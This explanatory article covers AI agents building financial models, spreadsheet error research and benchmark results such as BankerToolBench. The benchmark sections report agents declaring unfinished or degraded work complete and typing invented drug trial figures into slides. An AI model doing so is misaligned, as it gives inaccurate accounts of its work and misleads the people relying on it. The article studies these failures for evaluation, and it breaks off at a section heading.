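# AI agents in financial modelling, forecasting and scenario analysis, and what they mean for analysts' work

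## What a financial model is and how an AI agent builds one

A financial model is a spreadsheet that computes a company's or a deal's future results from stated assumptions, such as how fast sales will grow or what interest a lender will charge. Investment banks, which advise companies on mergers, acquisitions and raising money, build models to work out what a business is worth and how much debt it can carry. Equity research analysts build them to forecast listed companies' earnings and set target prices for their shares. Corporate planning teams, often called FP&A (financial planning and analysis), build them to budget, compare results with the plan and update the forecast. AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code and files. They can now produce a whole financial model workbook in under an hour. How much of an analyst's job this covers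 depends on what other work the job involves.

People use these models to make large decisions. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on spreadsheet tasks, uses a case from a 2015 modelling competition in which a fund must decide whether to buy a fictional company, Macrohard, and at what price. An analyst projects the company's results over ten years and computes the internal rate of return, roughly the yearly return the fund would earn on its money. Managers and vice-presidents then review the workbook, dispute its assumptions and enter their own to see how the return changes. Because people other than the author operate the model, often in a hurry, much of what counts as good work in this field is about making the model easy for them to use.

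### From sales to debt

Most models are built on three financial statements. The income statement shows what a company earned and spent over a period, the balance sheet shows what it owns and owes on one date, and the cash flow statement shows the cash that came in and went out. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a primer from the US securities regulator, compares the income statement to a staircase, with sales at the top, a cost deducted at each step down, and profit at the bottom. A three-statement model links the statements so that a change in one assumption carries through to all three.

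A made-up company shows the links. It had sales of 100 last year and owes 40 at 5% interest. Running costs are 80% of sales, and tax is 20% of profit. At the end of each year, customers owe the company 10% of that year's sales. The company spends 8 on machinery and uses all remaining cash to repay debt.

| | Sales grow 10% | Sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 110 | 100 |
| Running costs | −88 | −80 |
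| Depreciation (wear on machinery) | −5 | −5 |
| Interest | −2 | −2 |
| Tax | −3 | −2.6 |
| Net profit | 12 | 10.4 |
| Add back depreciation (no cash leaves) | +5 | +5 |
| Rise in unpaid customer bills | −1 | 0 |
| Machinery | −8 | −8 |
| Cash left to repay debt | 8 | 7.4 |
| Debt at year-end | 32 | 32.6 |

Growth adds 1.6 to profit but only 0.6 to cash, because customers owe 1 more at the end of the year. Lower debt then reduces interest and raises profit the next year, and so on through the forecast.

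The analyst can check these figures with the balance sheet, where assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. In the growth case, assets rise by 4 (1 of unpaid bills and 3 of machinery after wear). Debt falls by 8 and equity rises by the profit of 12, so liabilities plus equity also rise by 4. If the analyst forgets the unpaid bills when calculating cash, the two sides differ by 1.

Circular references cause problems for both people and agents. The table charges interest on the opening debt of 40, but a model may instead charge it on the average of opening and closing debt. Interest then depends on closing debt, closing debt depends on cash, and cash depends on interest. Excel can solve this by recalculating until the numbers settle (here at interest of about 1.80 and closing debt of 31.84). *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MBABench that makes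 all of its tasks public, calls for a circular model to include a switch that turns the loop off, so that someone can look for errors without it.

### The main types of model

A DCF (discounted cash flow) model values a company by forecasting its cash flows and converting them into today's money using a discount rate that reflects risk. That rate is usually the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the blended return that shareholders and lenders require. Analysts often compare the result with a comparables valuation, which takes the price-to-earnings ratio (or a similar multiple) of similar listed companies and applies it to the company being valued.

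An LBO (leveraged buyout) is the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money, and an LBO model estimates the buyer's return. Suppose a fund buys a company for 100, of which it borrows 70. Over five years the company's cash repays 30 of the debt, and the fund then sells the company for the same 100. After repaying the remaining 40, the fund keeps 60. That is twice the 30 it invested, a return of about 15% a year, even though the company's value did not rise. Borrowing magnifies losses in the same way, so the debt schedule is the most important part of the model.

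A merger model combines two companies' forecasts to show whether the buyer's earnings per share would go up or down. For example, suppose a buyer that earns 100 on 50 shares, or 2.00 a share, acquires a company that earns 20. The buyer's earnings per share rise to 2.07 if it pays with 8 new shares, but fall to 1.94 if it has to issue 12. Real merger models also include the cost savings the two companies expect, the financing and the fees.

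Junior bankers build all of these. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 test assignments based on a survey of investment bankers about their routine work. Of these, 18 are DCFs, 15 are LBO or credit models and 6 are merger models. Most of the rest are pitch documents, comparables and market updates.

### Why one input matters so much

If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, its DCF value collapses into one line:

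value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth)

The formula is the sum of an infinite series of discounted cash flows. The first term is next year's cash flow divided by (1 + discount rate), and each later term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + growth rate) / (1 + discount rate). The sum is finite as long as the discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

With a cash flow of 10, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, the value is 10 / 0.06 = 166.7. With a discount rate of 8%, it is 10 / 0.05 = 200. Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raises the value by 20% because the cash flow is divided by the gap between the two rates, which is small. The grid below is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one or two inputs at a time to show how much the result changes.

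| Discount rate | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 166.7 | 200.0 | 250.0 |
| 9% | 142.9 | 166.7 | 200.0 |
| 10% | 125.0 | 142.9 | 166.7 |

The value doubles from one corner of the table to the other, though neither input moves more than one percentage point from its middle value. Debt makes the value of the shares even more sensitive to the inputs. If the company owes 40, the shares are worth 126.7 at a 9% discount rate and 160 at 8%, a difference of 26%.

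A working DCF forecasts the first several years line by line and uses the formula only for the years after that (the "terminal value"). The valuation still depends heavily on the formula, because in the 9% and 3% case about three-quarters of the 166.7 comes from cash flows after year five.

Professionals do not agree on these inputs. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, compared valuation workbooks that different practising analysts had built for the same company. The median gap between two analysts was 1.47 percentage points for the discount rate and 25% for the share price. The price figure comes from only 17 pairs of workbooks, some of which used accounts from different years, so the exact number deserves little weight. But even when both analysts used the same year's accounts, no pair of share prices was within 10% of each other. An agent could therefore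 write every formula correctly and still produce a valuation far from a given analyst's, and nobody could tell from the valuations alone which was wrong.

### The steps of the work

The job of producing and using a model divides into seven steps:

1. Gather data: past accounts, share prices, regulatory filings, and the documents a client or a colleague supplies.
2. Choose assumptions, with a source or a reason for each.
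3. Build formulas. Separate schedules for sales, costs, equipment, tax and debt feed the three statements.
4. Check. Some checks are mechanical (whether the balance sheet balances, whether the model ever repays more debt than the company owes). Others compare the results with outside figures, such as the margins of similar companies.
5. Run scenarios, meaning recompute the model under several consistent sets of assumptions, such as base, good and bad cases.
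6. Present the result in a summary sheet, a memo or slides.
7. Defend it: answer questions from a client, a board or an investment committee, and rework the model where they are not convinced.

In practice, people constantly return to earlier steps. An analyst goes back to the formulas when a check fails, and the whole team revisits the assumptions when a manager is sceptical.

Building the model is usually the most time-consuming part of a task, according to Poeltl and colleagues' estimates of the hours that a modeller with three or more years' experience would need for each of their 101 tasks. They put the longest task at 33 hours. But the time a step takes is a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI*, a 2026 presentation, Schnoor lists 100 questions to ask of a model that an agent has built. Many concern mechanics, such as whether inputs are buried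 inside formulas, or whether the balance sheet balances without a "plug", a figure inserted to force the two sides to match. Others can't be answered from the file, such as whether the company will ever sell one of its divisions, whether it has to keep a minimum amount of cash, and where the assumptions came from and whether they are defensible.

Schnoor also argues that a board looks at the person presenting, not at the AI, and that credibility comes from being able to explain why the model works as it does. Schnoor runs the Financial Modeling Institute, which sells exams in building models from scratch, and so has a stake in that conclusion. But the argument would apply even to a flawless workbook built by an agent if nobody in the room understood it.

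Tests of agents cover different parts of this list. Poeltl and colleagues give the agent its assumptions, so their test mostly covers building and checking. Lu and colleagues supply three years of accounts and leave the forecasts and the discount rate to the agent. Lau and colleagues also require the agent to search company filings and a market-data service. All three tests end when the agent delivers its files, and nobody questions it about them afterwards, so the results provide almost no information about the last step.

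### How an agent fills a workbook

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a harness gives it tools, returns the results of each action and manages its steps. Lu and colleagues published their harness settings and instructions in full, which makes the process easy to follow.

The agent receives the input workbook as text that lists each cell's address and value. It must produce a workbook with eleven named sheets, a short investment memo, and a file that lists every key assumption with its source. It has one tool for running commands on a computer and another for writing files. It writes a Python program that uses openpyxl, a code library for reading and writing Excel files, to put labels, inputs and formulas into cells. It then runs the program, reads any error messages, inspects the workbook and rewrites the parts that failed. It can do this for up to 50 rounds or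 30 minutes, whichever ends first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the 24 agents in the test, took a median of 20 minutes per model. Senior analysts took 200 minutes on assignments from the same set, and their models scored much higher.

The agent also needs to recalculate the workbook after writing formulas, because openpyxl stores each formula as text and computes nothing. A new valuation sheet would contain the formula that divides 10 by 0.06, but not the result, 166.7. Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions for agents, in a copy on the documentation site Mintlify, therefore include running a script that opens the file in LibreOffice, a free office suite, recalculates every sheet and lists the location of each error, such as a division by zero or a reference to a missing cell. The script doesn't catch a formula that adds up the wrong rows, because the result is still an ordinary-looking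 number.

Other harnesses arrange the same loop differently. Poeltl and colleagues' harness recalculates after every formula edit and stops after 40 calls to the language model, whereas some agents in BankerToolBench made as many as 539 calls on a single assignment. Commercial add-ins work inside the open spreadsheet. Anthropic says Claude for Excel can change assumptions while keeping the formulas that depend on them intact. Microsoft says Copilot has a mode that lists the cells, formulas and assumptions it intends to change, then logs each edit under Copilot's name. These features matter mainly to whoever has to review the result.

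It is unclear how much the harness affects quality. Lau and colleagues ran two language models in three open-source harnesses and found that changing the harness moved scores by about two points at most. Poeltl and colleagues compared commercial products and found large differences in how many workbooks met their full standard, even when the products used the same language model. The share of correct answers varied much less, so the product seems to affect a workbook's layout and documentation more than its arithmetic.

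### Grading, and the trouble with a typed number

A finished workbook can have thousands of cells and no single right layout, so researchers grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry weights. In BankerToolBench, a rubric has 150 criteria on average. Each is pass or fail and weighs 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, and the score is the weight of the passed criteria as a percentage of the total. A workbook can therefore score high despite a fatal fault. If the weights add up to 500, a workbook that fails only one critical 10-point criterion still scores 98%. Poeltl and colleagues also note that an agent that returned their input file unchanged would generally score around 50%, because so many criteria concern format and structure. Both groups therefore also report how many workbooks meet a threshold for acceptable work.

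A second language model, called the judge, usually does the grading. It receives the workbook and the rubric, often with a reference solution, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Poeltl and colleagues found that their judge erred towards leniency when they compared it with human experts on 12 workbooks. It missed 11% of the faults the experts had found and wrongly reported a fault on just under 2% of the criteria that the workbooks met.

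Hard-coded values are a fault that comes up in all four of these research projects. A hard-coded value is a number typed into a cell where a formula should compute it. Modellers do type inputs, which they mark in blue so that others know what they may change, but a typed number in a calculation is a fault even when it is correct. Suppose the valuation cell from the earlier example contains a typed 166.7. A manager changes the discount rate from 9% to 8%, and the cell still shows 166.7 when the answer is now 200. Excel displays no error, so the manager has no reason to suspect one. The fault is even harder to spot when only one number inside a formula is typed. If the analyst wrote the 3% growth rate into the formula itself, the value still changes with the discount rate, so the model appears to work, but changing the growth cell has no effect.

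Agents can easily make this mistake because they can calculate everything in Python and paste in the answers. Lu and colleagues forbid it in their instructions, calling hard-coded outputs "a silent bug". Lau and colleagues describe it as unacceptable in investment banking. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, an agent filled the output columns with pasted results. The numbers were right, so a grader with only an answer key would have passed the workbook, but the judge failed it because no reviewer could have traced how the agent got them.

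## How often people's spreadsheets are wrong: the Dartmouth audits

People also type numbers over formulas, so to judge agents' workbooks fairly, we need to know how often people's own are wrong. The best-documented evidence comes from two audits by researchers at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business in the mid-2000s. In the first, they found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of the formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets. In the second, which covered 25 more spreadsheets, the builders confirmed errors in 16, and in 11 of those an error changed a result.

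### Fifty working spreadsheets

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, collected completed spreadsheets from sources including consulting companies, a bank, a college, an energy firm and the web. The sample was not random and included more than financial models. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 were distinct, depending on which program counted them, and the rest were copies.

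The auditors were business and engineering students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours' training in the procedure. They had no contact with the people who had built the spreadsheets. The procedure has eleven steps, which come down to this:

1. Run two commercial auditing programs, and record the purpose of each sheet and the functions it uses.
2. Study a map that marks each cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. A typed number in a row of formulas stands out at once.
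3. Investigate the cells that the programs flag, such as formulas that refer to a blank cell.
4. Read every formula not yet reviewed.
5. Change inputs to see whether the results respond sensibly.
6. Rate the design and record the time taken.

An audit took 3.25 hours on average. Auditors found 44% of the errors using the maps, 34% using the main program's automatic tests, and 18% by reading the remaining formulas. They would have found more by reading formulas if they had done that first. About 90% of the automatic flags were false alarms.

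The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets. They counted a faulty formula copied across four cells as one error with four error cells. On that basis, they found 483 errors and 4,855 error cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas.

| Kind of error | Errors | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding (a typed number in a formula) | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference (the formula points to the wrong cell) | 159 | 1,074 |
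| Logic (the formula does the wrong calculation) | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copy and paste | 17 | 206 |
| Omission (something is missing from the formula) | 13 | 65 |
| Data input | 6 | 10 |

Hard-coding is the largest group of errors, though it often leaves the current result correct. Excluding it lowers the cell error rate from 1.79% to about 1.0%. The same team's *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* reports a range of 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of error, and wide variation between spreadsheets.

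### Twenty-five spreadsheets and the people who built them

In its other audit, the Dartmouth team checked suspected errors with the people who had built the spreadsheets. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, reprints the results. Two consulting companies, a large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college each volunteered five fairly large spreadsheets that the volunteers had built within the past year. Two researchers examined each spreadsheet independently and discussed the suspected errors with its builder, and each was then classified as an error, poor practice or no error. The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the output changed.

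Of 381 suspected errors, only 117 turned out to be errors, and 70 of those affected the results. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, suspected errors were not checked with the builders, so the count probably includes some formulas that the builders could have defended.

The biggest error changed an output by $110 million. In four workbooks the largest error changed an output by more than 100%, and in one of them by 416%. A small percentage can still be a large sum. In another workbook no error changed an output by more than 3.6%, but the largest change was $14 million. These figures measure changes in spreadsheet outputs, which are not the same as financial losses.

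The errors were also concentrated. Two workbooks from one organisation contained 66 of the 117, while the five from a small consulting company contained none. Croll calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are free of errors, the chance of five clean ones in a row is only about 0.1%. That figure overstates how unlikely the result was, because Croll singled out the company after seeing its results, and the company may have sent its best work. Still, the researchers had raised only five suspicions across its five workbooks. Croll infers that the company must test its spreadsheets thoroughly, but nobody observed how it built them.

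Most spreadsheet users do little testing. The Tuck School of Business' *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2006) covers 1,597 people, 30% of them in finance jobs and nearly all experienced with spreadsheets. Only 24% said they always tested their models, and 17% never did. The most common method was "use common sense", at 67%, while 46% examined formulas individually. Most of those who tested spent 10% of their time or less on it. Two-thirds said their organisation had no standards for spreadsheets, and 3% said their organisation used auditing software. The survey is two decades old and covers many occupations, so it can't show how a bank's deal team checks a model today.

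### Where "90% of spreadsheets contain errors" comes from

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected other people's audits since the 1990s, and the popular claim that about 90% of spreadsheets contain errors comes from these collections. The table in Panko (2000), *Spreadsheet Errors*, covers 367 spreadsheets, and auditors found errors in only 24% of them. Most of the 367 were British tax spreadsheets, for which the auditor reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. Panko argued that the older audits used weak methods, so he gave more weight to those from 1997 onwards, which found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. In a later version with more audits, including 30 of project finance models (which forecast whether, say, a power station can repay its loans), the figure was 94% of 88 spreadsheets.

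Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, concluded that this evidence was too weak for a reliable estimate. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most said little or nothing about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors. Panko's average cell error rate of 5.2% was even less reliable, because it came from 43 spreadsheets, of which 30 were the project finance models. The auditors of those models, Lawrence and Lee of the consultancy Mercer, had raised "issues", rather than reported errors, about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in initial versions, which the modellers then revised an average of six times.

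That makes the Mercer figure a poor guide to finished spreadsheets, but of these audits, Mercer's is the closest to analysts' work. The models had about 2,200 distinct formulas on average, so a typical first version would have drawn about 150 queries. An agent's first draft is better compared with one of those first versions than with a model that has been revised six times.

The share of spreadsheets "with errors" depends heavily on the definition:

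| Spreadsheets | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 273 British tax spreadsheets (1992) | Errors that required extra tax | 11% |
| 25 in the Dartmouth audit with builders | Confirmed errors that changed a result | 44% |
| The same 25 | Any confirmed error | 64% |
| 23 audited by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand | Results off by at least 5% | 91% |
| 50 in the Dartmouth audit without builders | Any of six kinds, including hard-coding | 94% |
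| 30 project finance models | Any issue with an initial version | 100% |

Different definitions of an error don't fully explain why the audits found different error rates. Coopers & Lybrand used a strict definition and still found errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited, perhaps because the spreadsheets that reach a commercial auditor are unusually large or problematic. None of the samples was random, so averaging the results doesn't give the error rate for spreadsheets in general.

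The figure still appears in recent writing, but none of the sources described here audited any new spreadsheets. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed research up to June 2022 and mentioned in their introduction that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contained faults, citing two earlier papers. A press article on the review, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), presented the number as a new finding and added the word "critical". A commenter on Slashdot (2024), a technology forum, traced the two cited papers to 2007 and 2009. Tennent and Partington (2024), in *How to review a spreadsheet*, a set of slides for auditors, credited Panko with finding that "as many as 90%" of spreadsheets contain a mistake.

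### Error rates in the laboratory

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of definition because participants build a small spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so the researchers can identify every error. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone, and found errors in 3.9% of cells. Four large collections of data on commercial programming show similar rates, from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Panko therefore blames the limits of human attention rather than spreadsheet software.

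Experience did not clearly reduce errors in one experiment that Panko reports. Undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, and business students with at least 250 hours' experience of building spreadsheets made errors in 1.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Working together had a clearer effect on another task, where people working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells and groups of three in 1.0%.

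People were also far too confident. In one of these experiments, the median builder estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of builders had made at least one.

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets, which teams often develop over long periods and use repeatedly. The 3.9% also isn't directly comparable with Dartmouth's 1.8%, because large working spreadsheets contain many copied formulas, which add cells much faster than they add decisions by the builder. In the audit of 50, the median spreadsheet with errors had seven, against a median of 105 or 193 distinct formulas, which gives a rate of roughly 4% to 7%. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another and includes hard-coding, but it gives no reason to think that working spreadsheets are much cleaner than laboratory ones.

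### From one formula to a whole model

Even a low error rate makes a large model likely to contain an error. Let *e* be the chance that a formula is wrong and *n* the number of distinct formulas. Each formula is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors are independent of one another, all *n* are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 distinct formulas has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

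| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 500 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

An analyst would have to make no more than about one error in every 9,500 formulas to have a 90% chance of building a 1,000-formula model with no errors. No study described here found anyone with an error rate close to that low.

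The assumption that errors are independent is wrong. Copying a formula also copies its errors, and the average error in the audit of 50 spreadsheets covered ten cells, so *n* should be the number of distinct formulas rather than the number of cells. Errors in distinct formulas can also be related, because an analyst who misunderstands depreciation will probably get it wrong in every schedule that uses it.

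Errors also cluster by builder and by firm. If the 117 confirmed errors had fallen at random across 25 workbooks of equal size, each workbook would have had less than a 1% chance of having none, but nine had none. Differences in size may explain some of this, but the consulting company's clean record suggests that care also plays a part.

When errors cluster, the formula overstates how many models contain one. Suppose half of all analysts never make a mistake and the other half get 2% of formulas wrong. The average rate is still 1%, but only 43% of all 100-formula models contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if every analyst had a 1% error rate. The faulty models contain more errors each, so a manager who finds one error in a workbook has good reason to look for others.

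The formula also gives the chance of an error, not the chance of a wrong answer. An error in a cell that no other cell uses doesn't change the result, and 47 of the 117 confirmed errors had no effect.

### Slips, wrong logic, omissions and poor assumptions

Panko and a colleague, Halverson, sorted errors that produce wrong numbers into three types by cause. The made-up company from the previous section, which owes 40 at 5% interest and pays 20% tax on its profit, can illustrate each of them:

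- A **mechanical error** is a slip of the hand or eye. The interest formula points to the tax rate instead of the interest rate, so interest comes out at 8 instead of 2.
- A **logic error** is a wrong calculation. The analyst computes tax on profit before deducting interest, which gives 3.4 instead of 3 in the growth case.
- An **omission error** leaves something out. The analyst forgets that customers have not yet paid some of their bills, and overstates cash by 1.

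Checking that the balance sheet balances would reveal the omission here, because the analyst recorded the unpaid bills on the balance sheet but not in the cash calculation. It would not reveal the tax error, because the wrong tax reduces profit and cash by the same 0.4, so the two sides still match. The sheet would also balance if the analyst had left the unpaid bills out of the whole model.

In one experiment that Panko cites, 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In the Dartmouth audit of 50 spreadsheets, omissions made up less than 3% of errors. The most likely reason is that an auditor who has only the spreadsheet can't easily see what is missing, whereas a laboratory researcher knows the full problem. If so, audits of finished spreadsheets undercount omissions. Experiments on finding errors, covered in a later section, also suggest this.

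An auditor often can't identify the cause of an error either. Poon and colleagues give the example of a company that pays salespeople 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% below that. The formula tests for sales "greater than" $1,500 instead of "greater than or equal to", so a salesperson who sells exactly $1,500 gets $45 instead of $75. The builder may have mistyped the formula or misread the policy, and the cell looks the same in both cases. The formula gives the right answer for every other sales figure, so the error could go unnoticed for years.

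None of these counts include poor assumptions. In the earlier DCF example, raising growth from 3% to 4% lifted the value from 166.7 to 200. An auditor would record a reference error if the analyst intended 3% but the formula picked up a cell containing 4%. The auditor would record nothing if the analyst thought 4% was right, although the valuation would still be 200.

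## BankerToolBench: agents given junior bankers' assignments

In early 2026, AI agents' work on junior bankers' assignments usually needed heavy correction before it could be used. Lau and colleagues at Handshake AI tested nine language models on BankerToolBench, a benchmark they published in April 2026. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached an acceptable standard on 16% of assignments. Bankers who reviewed outputs from two of the stronger models rated none of the outputs ready to send, though in most cases they would have worked from the agent's file instead of starting again.

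### The assignments

Handshake AI, part of the careers platform Handshake, supplies AI labs with professionals who help train and evaluate their models, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. Handshake AI consulted 502 current and former investment bankers. Of these, 193 reported how often junior bankers do each kind of work and how long it takes, and their answers largely determined the mix of assignments. Another 129 answered a survey about AI tools, and eight gave long interviews. The remaining 172, all with at least two years' experience, wrote and checked the assignments.

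Each of the 100 assignments closely follows a job that its author once did at a bank. The author wrote the request, did the work and drafted the rubric. A second banker reviewed all of it, and two more could send it back. Completing an assignment took the bankers five hours on average and 21 hours at most.

The agent receives a request like one from a senior banker, with somewhat more detail about conventions and formatting than a colleague would need. It also gets a data room, a folder of documents for the deal. It can look up share prices, accounts and analysts' estimates for about 690 US companies and search company filings, but it has no internet access. Each assignment is set on a past date, and the files and tools contain nothing later.

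Most assignments (86) call for an Excel workbook and about half (51) for slides. Thirty-six assignments require a workbook, slides and a PDF together, so the figures have to match across files. In the study's main harness, GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes and cost $1.10 per assignment, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 12 minutes and cost $2.00.

### The score and the judge

An assignment's score is the percentage of the rubric's total points that the work earns. One assignment asks for a DCF of Uber, and Lau and colleagues print three of its 158 criteria. Of those three, Claude Opus 4.6 failed two worth 10 points each and passed one worth 5, so on them alone it would score 5 out of 25, or 20%. It scored 44% on the full rubric.

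When several bankers criticised the same piece of work, they pointed out "vastly different flaws", and committees struggled to agree on criteria for the rubrics. The researchers eventually gave the committees draft criteria written by a language model, templates for each type of assignment, and target weights for six categories: technical correctness, presentation, following instructions, traceable sources, consistency between files, and disclosure of risks. This made the rubrics more uniform. It also means that scores partly reflect how much the researchers, advised by senior bankers, thought each category should count.

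The judge is itself an agent that can open a workbook, inspect its formulas and run code. To check its grading, two bankers independently graded work on 13 assignments against a total of 1,356 criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, about as often as the two bankers, who matched them 90.9% and 85.8% of the time. The bankers had an advantage because their own grades had helped decide the verdicts.

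The judge's mistakes lean towards leniency, though. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and failed only 6.7% of those they had passed. These rates imply that the judge passed about 62% of all criteria, compared with about 58% for the bankers, so the published scores are probably a few points too high. The judge was most lenient on whether the agent had followed instructions, where it passed 40% of the criteria that the bankers had failed.

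### What "acceptable" means

GPT-5.4's results look very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average score | 58.1 out of 100 |
| Assignments with a score above 80 ("acceptable"), average of three runs | 16% |
| Assignments with a score above 80 in all three runs | 13% |
| Assignments with a score above 80 in at least one of three runs | 23% |
| Assignments that passed every 10-point ("critical") criterion | 2% |
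| Outputs that bankers rated "sendable as-is" (includes Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% |

On average, GPT-5.4 failed criteria carrying 42% of the weight. The next four models were close behind, with scores from 52.3 to 56.1, but their work reached the acceptable standard less often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 met it 9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with a score of 29.4 and produced no acceptable work.

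The strictest figure computed from the rubric is the 2% of GPT-5.4's outputs that met every critical criterion. Bankers had reviewed each of these criteria to make sure that failing it would make the work unfit to show a client, so by their standard the other 98% contained at least one disqualifying fault. Even an output that met them all might not be ready to send.

The 16% is an estimate of how often bankers would find the work nearly good enough. The threshold is based on 172 ratings that 21 bankers gave to outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to the charts that The Decoder reproduces, 13% of the ratings were "needs light edits", 19% "moderate edits", 41% "major rework" and 27% "unusable". Lau and colleagues counted light edits or better as acceptable and found that a cutoff of 80 best predicted an acceptable rating. Outputs that scored above 80 were 3.35 times as likely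 to be rated acceptable as those below.

Outputs that scored above 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as those that scored below, but bankers still usually wanted more than light edits to them. Only 13% of all ratings were acceptable, so the rate for outputs below 80 can't have been higher than 13%, and the rate for outputs above 80 can't have been higher than about 44% (3.35 × 13%). A better threshold would probably not have helped much, because the bankers disagreed with one another almost as much as they disagreed with the score.

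Running the agent again rarely turned a failure into a pass. GPT-5.4 passed 13 assignments in every run and another 10 in some runs, but never passed the other 77.

In 69% of the ratings, the banker would have worked from the agent's output instead of starting from scratch. Only 32% of ratings called for moderate edits or less, so bankers would have kept many drafts that they thought needed major rework. In 55% of ratings, they put the chance of a bad outcome, such as a lost deal or harsh feedback, above 99% if the work were sent unchanged. Lau and colleagues did not measure how long the repairs would take, so the study can't show how much of the five hours an agent would save.

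### How GPT-5.4 went wrong

To find out where attempts failed, the researchers had a language model read the record of each failed GPT-5.4 attempt and pick out the earliest step that was clearly wrong. They then grouped these steps into four types:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Faulty code or formulas | 41% |
| Faulty reasoning | 27% |
| Giving up on finding data | 18% |
| Inventing data | 13% |

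These are shares of first mistakes. One workbook can contain several kinds of fault, and other models may fail in other proportions.

Many of the code failures involved a bad repair. In one assignment, the agent wrote a 550-line program to produce a one-page slide about Zoom. The program crashed because one line used a function that doesn't exist. The agent deleted that line and declared the job finished, which left the slide's table without borders. The slide scored 11, so it must have had other faults.

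Another code failure left every figure in a model hard-coded. The agent was asked for a workbook showing how Datadog's earnings per share would change if it bought PagerDuty, a smaller software company, with cash, shares, or half of each. The agent wrote a helper function for putting formulas into cells but never used it. Instead, it did the calculations in Python and pasted the results into the workbook, which scored 22.

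The reasoning failures were often mistakes that a trained banker would recognise at once, such as valuing a loss-making company on a multiple of its earnings. In one merger model, the agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. This makes revenue and the profit margin wrong. Profit is still right if the model's other costs are fixed amounts, which makes the mistake easy to miss, but it is wrong too if costs are a percentage of sales. In the made-up company from the first section, where running costs are 80% of sales, entering savings of 5 as sales would raise profit before tax by 1 instead of 5.

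Agents often repeated failing requests pointlessly before giving up on data. In one task, a comparison of several companies' bonds, the agent requested five filings, and four of the requests failed. The error message named a tool that would list the available filings, and the agent had used that tool earlier in the task. It repeated the failing request four more times, then built the sheet from the one filing it had and reported that the work was complete.

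Invented data is the least common type and probably the hardest for a reviewer to notice. A reviewer can spot a missing formula by clicking on the cell, but has to search for the source to discover that a trial result was invented. One assignment was a table of competing drugs, with footnotes citing the trials and data sources. The agent found no filings for one of the drugs. It wrote during the task that it wanted a firmer source than memory alone, but then typed specific trial results for that drug into the slide.

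### Work that looks finished

Some faults appear only when someone compares different parts of the work. One agent's pitch document gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The first figure was for the last twelve months and the second for 2025, so both might be defensible, but to a client they would look inconsistent. In another deck, the agent used Netflix's red as an accent colour instead of the bank's standard blue.

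Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap between presentation and technical correctness. It scored highest of the nine models on presentation, with 63% of the available points, but earned only 47% on technical correctness, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4. It hard-coded most of the key values in its financial models, a fault it shared with Claude Opus 4.5.

Bankers didn't reliably notice hard-coded values. In a blind comparison, they chose the better of two outputs for the same assignment. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, many admitted that they had not checked whether the key values were formulas. A banker's overall impression of a workbook is therefore weak evidence that the model works. The readiness ratings may be weak evidence too, and they are too generous if the raters also missed hard-coded values.

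### Two assignments up close

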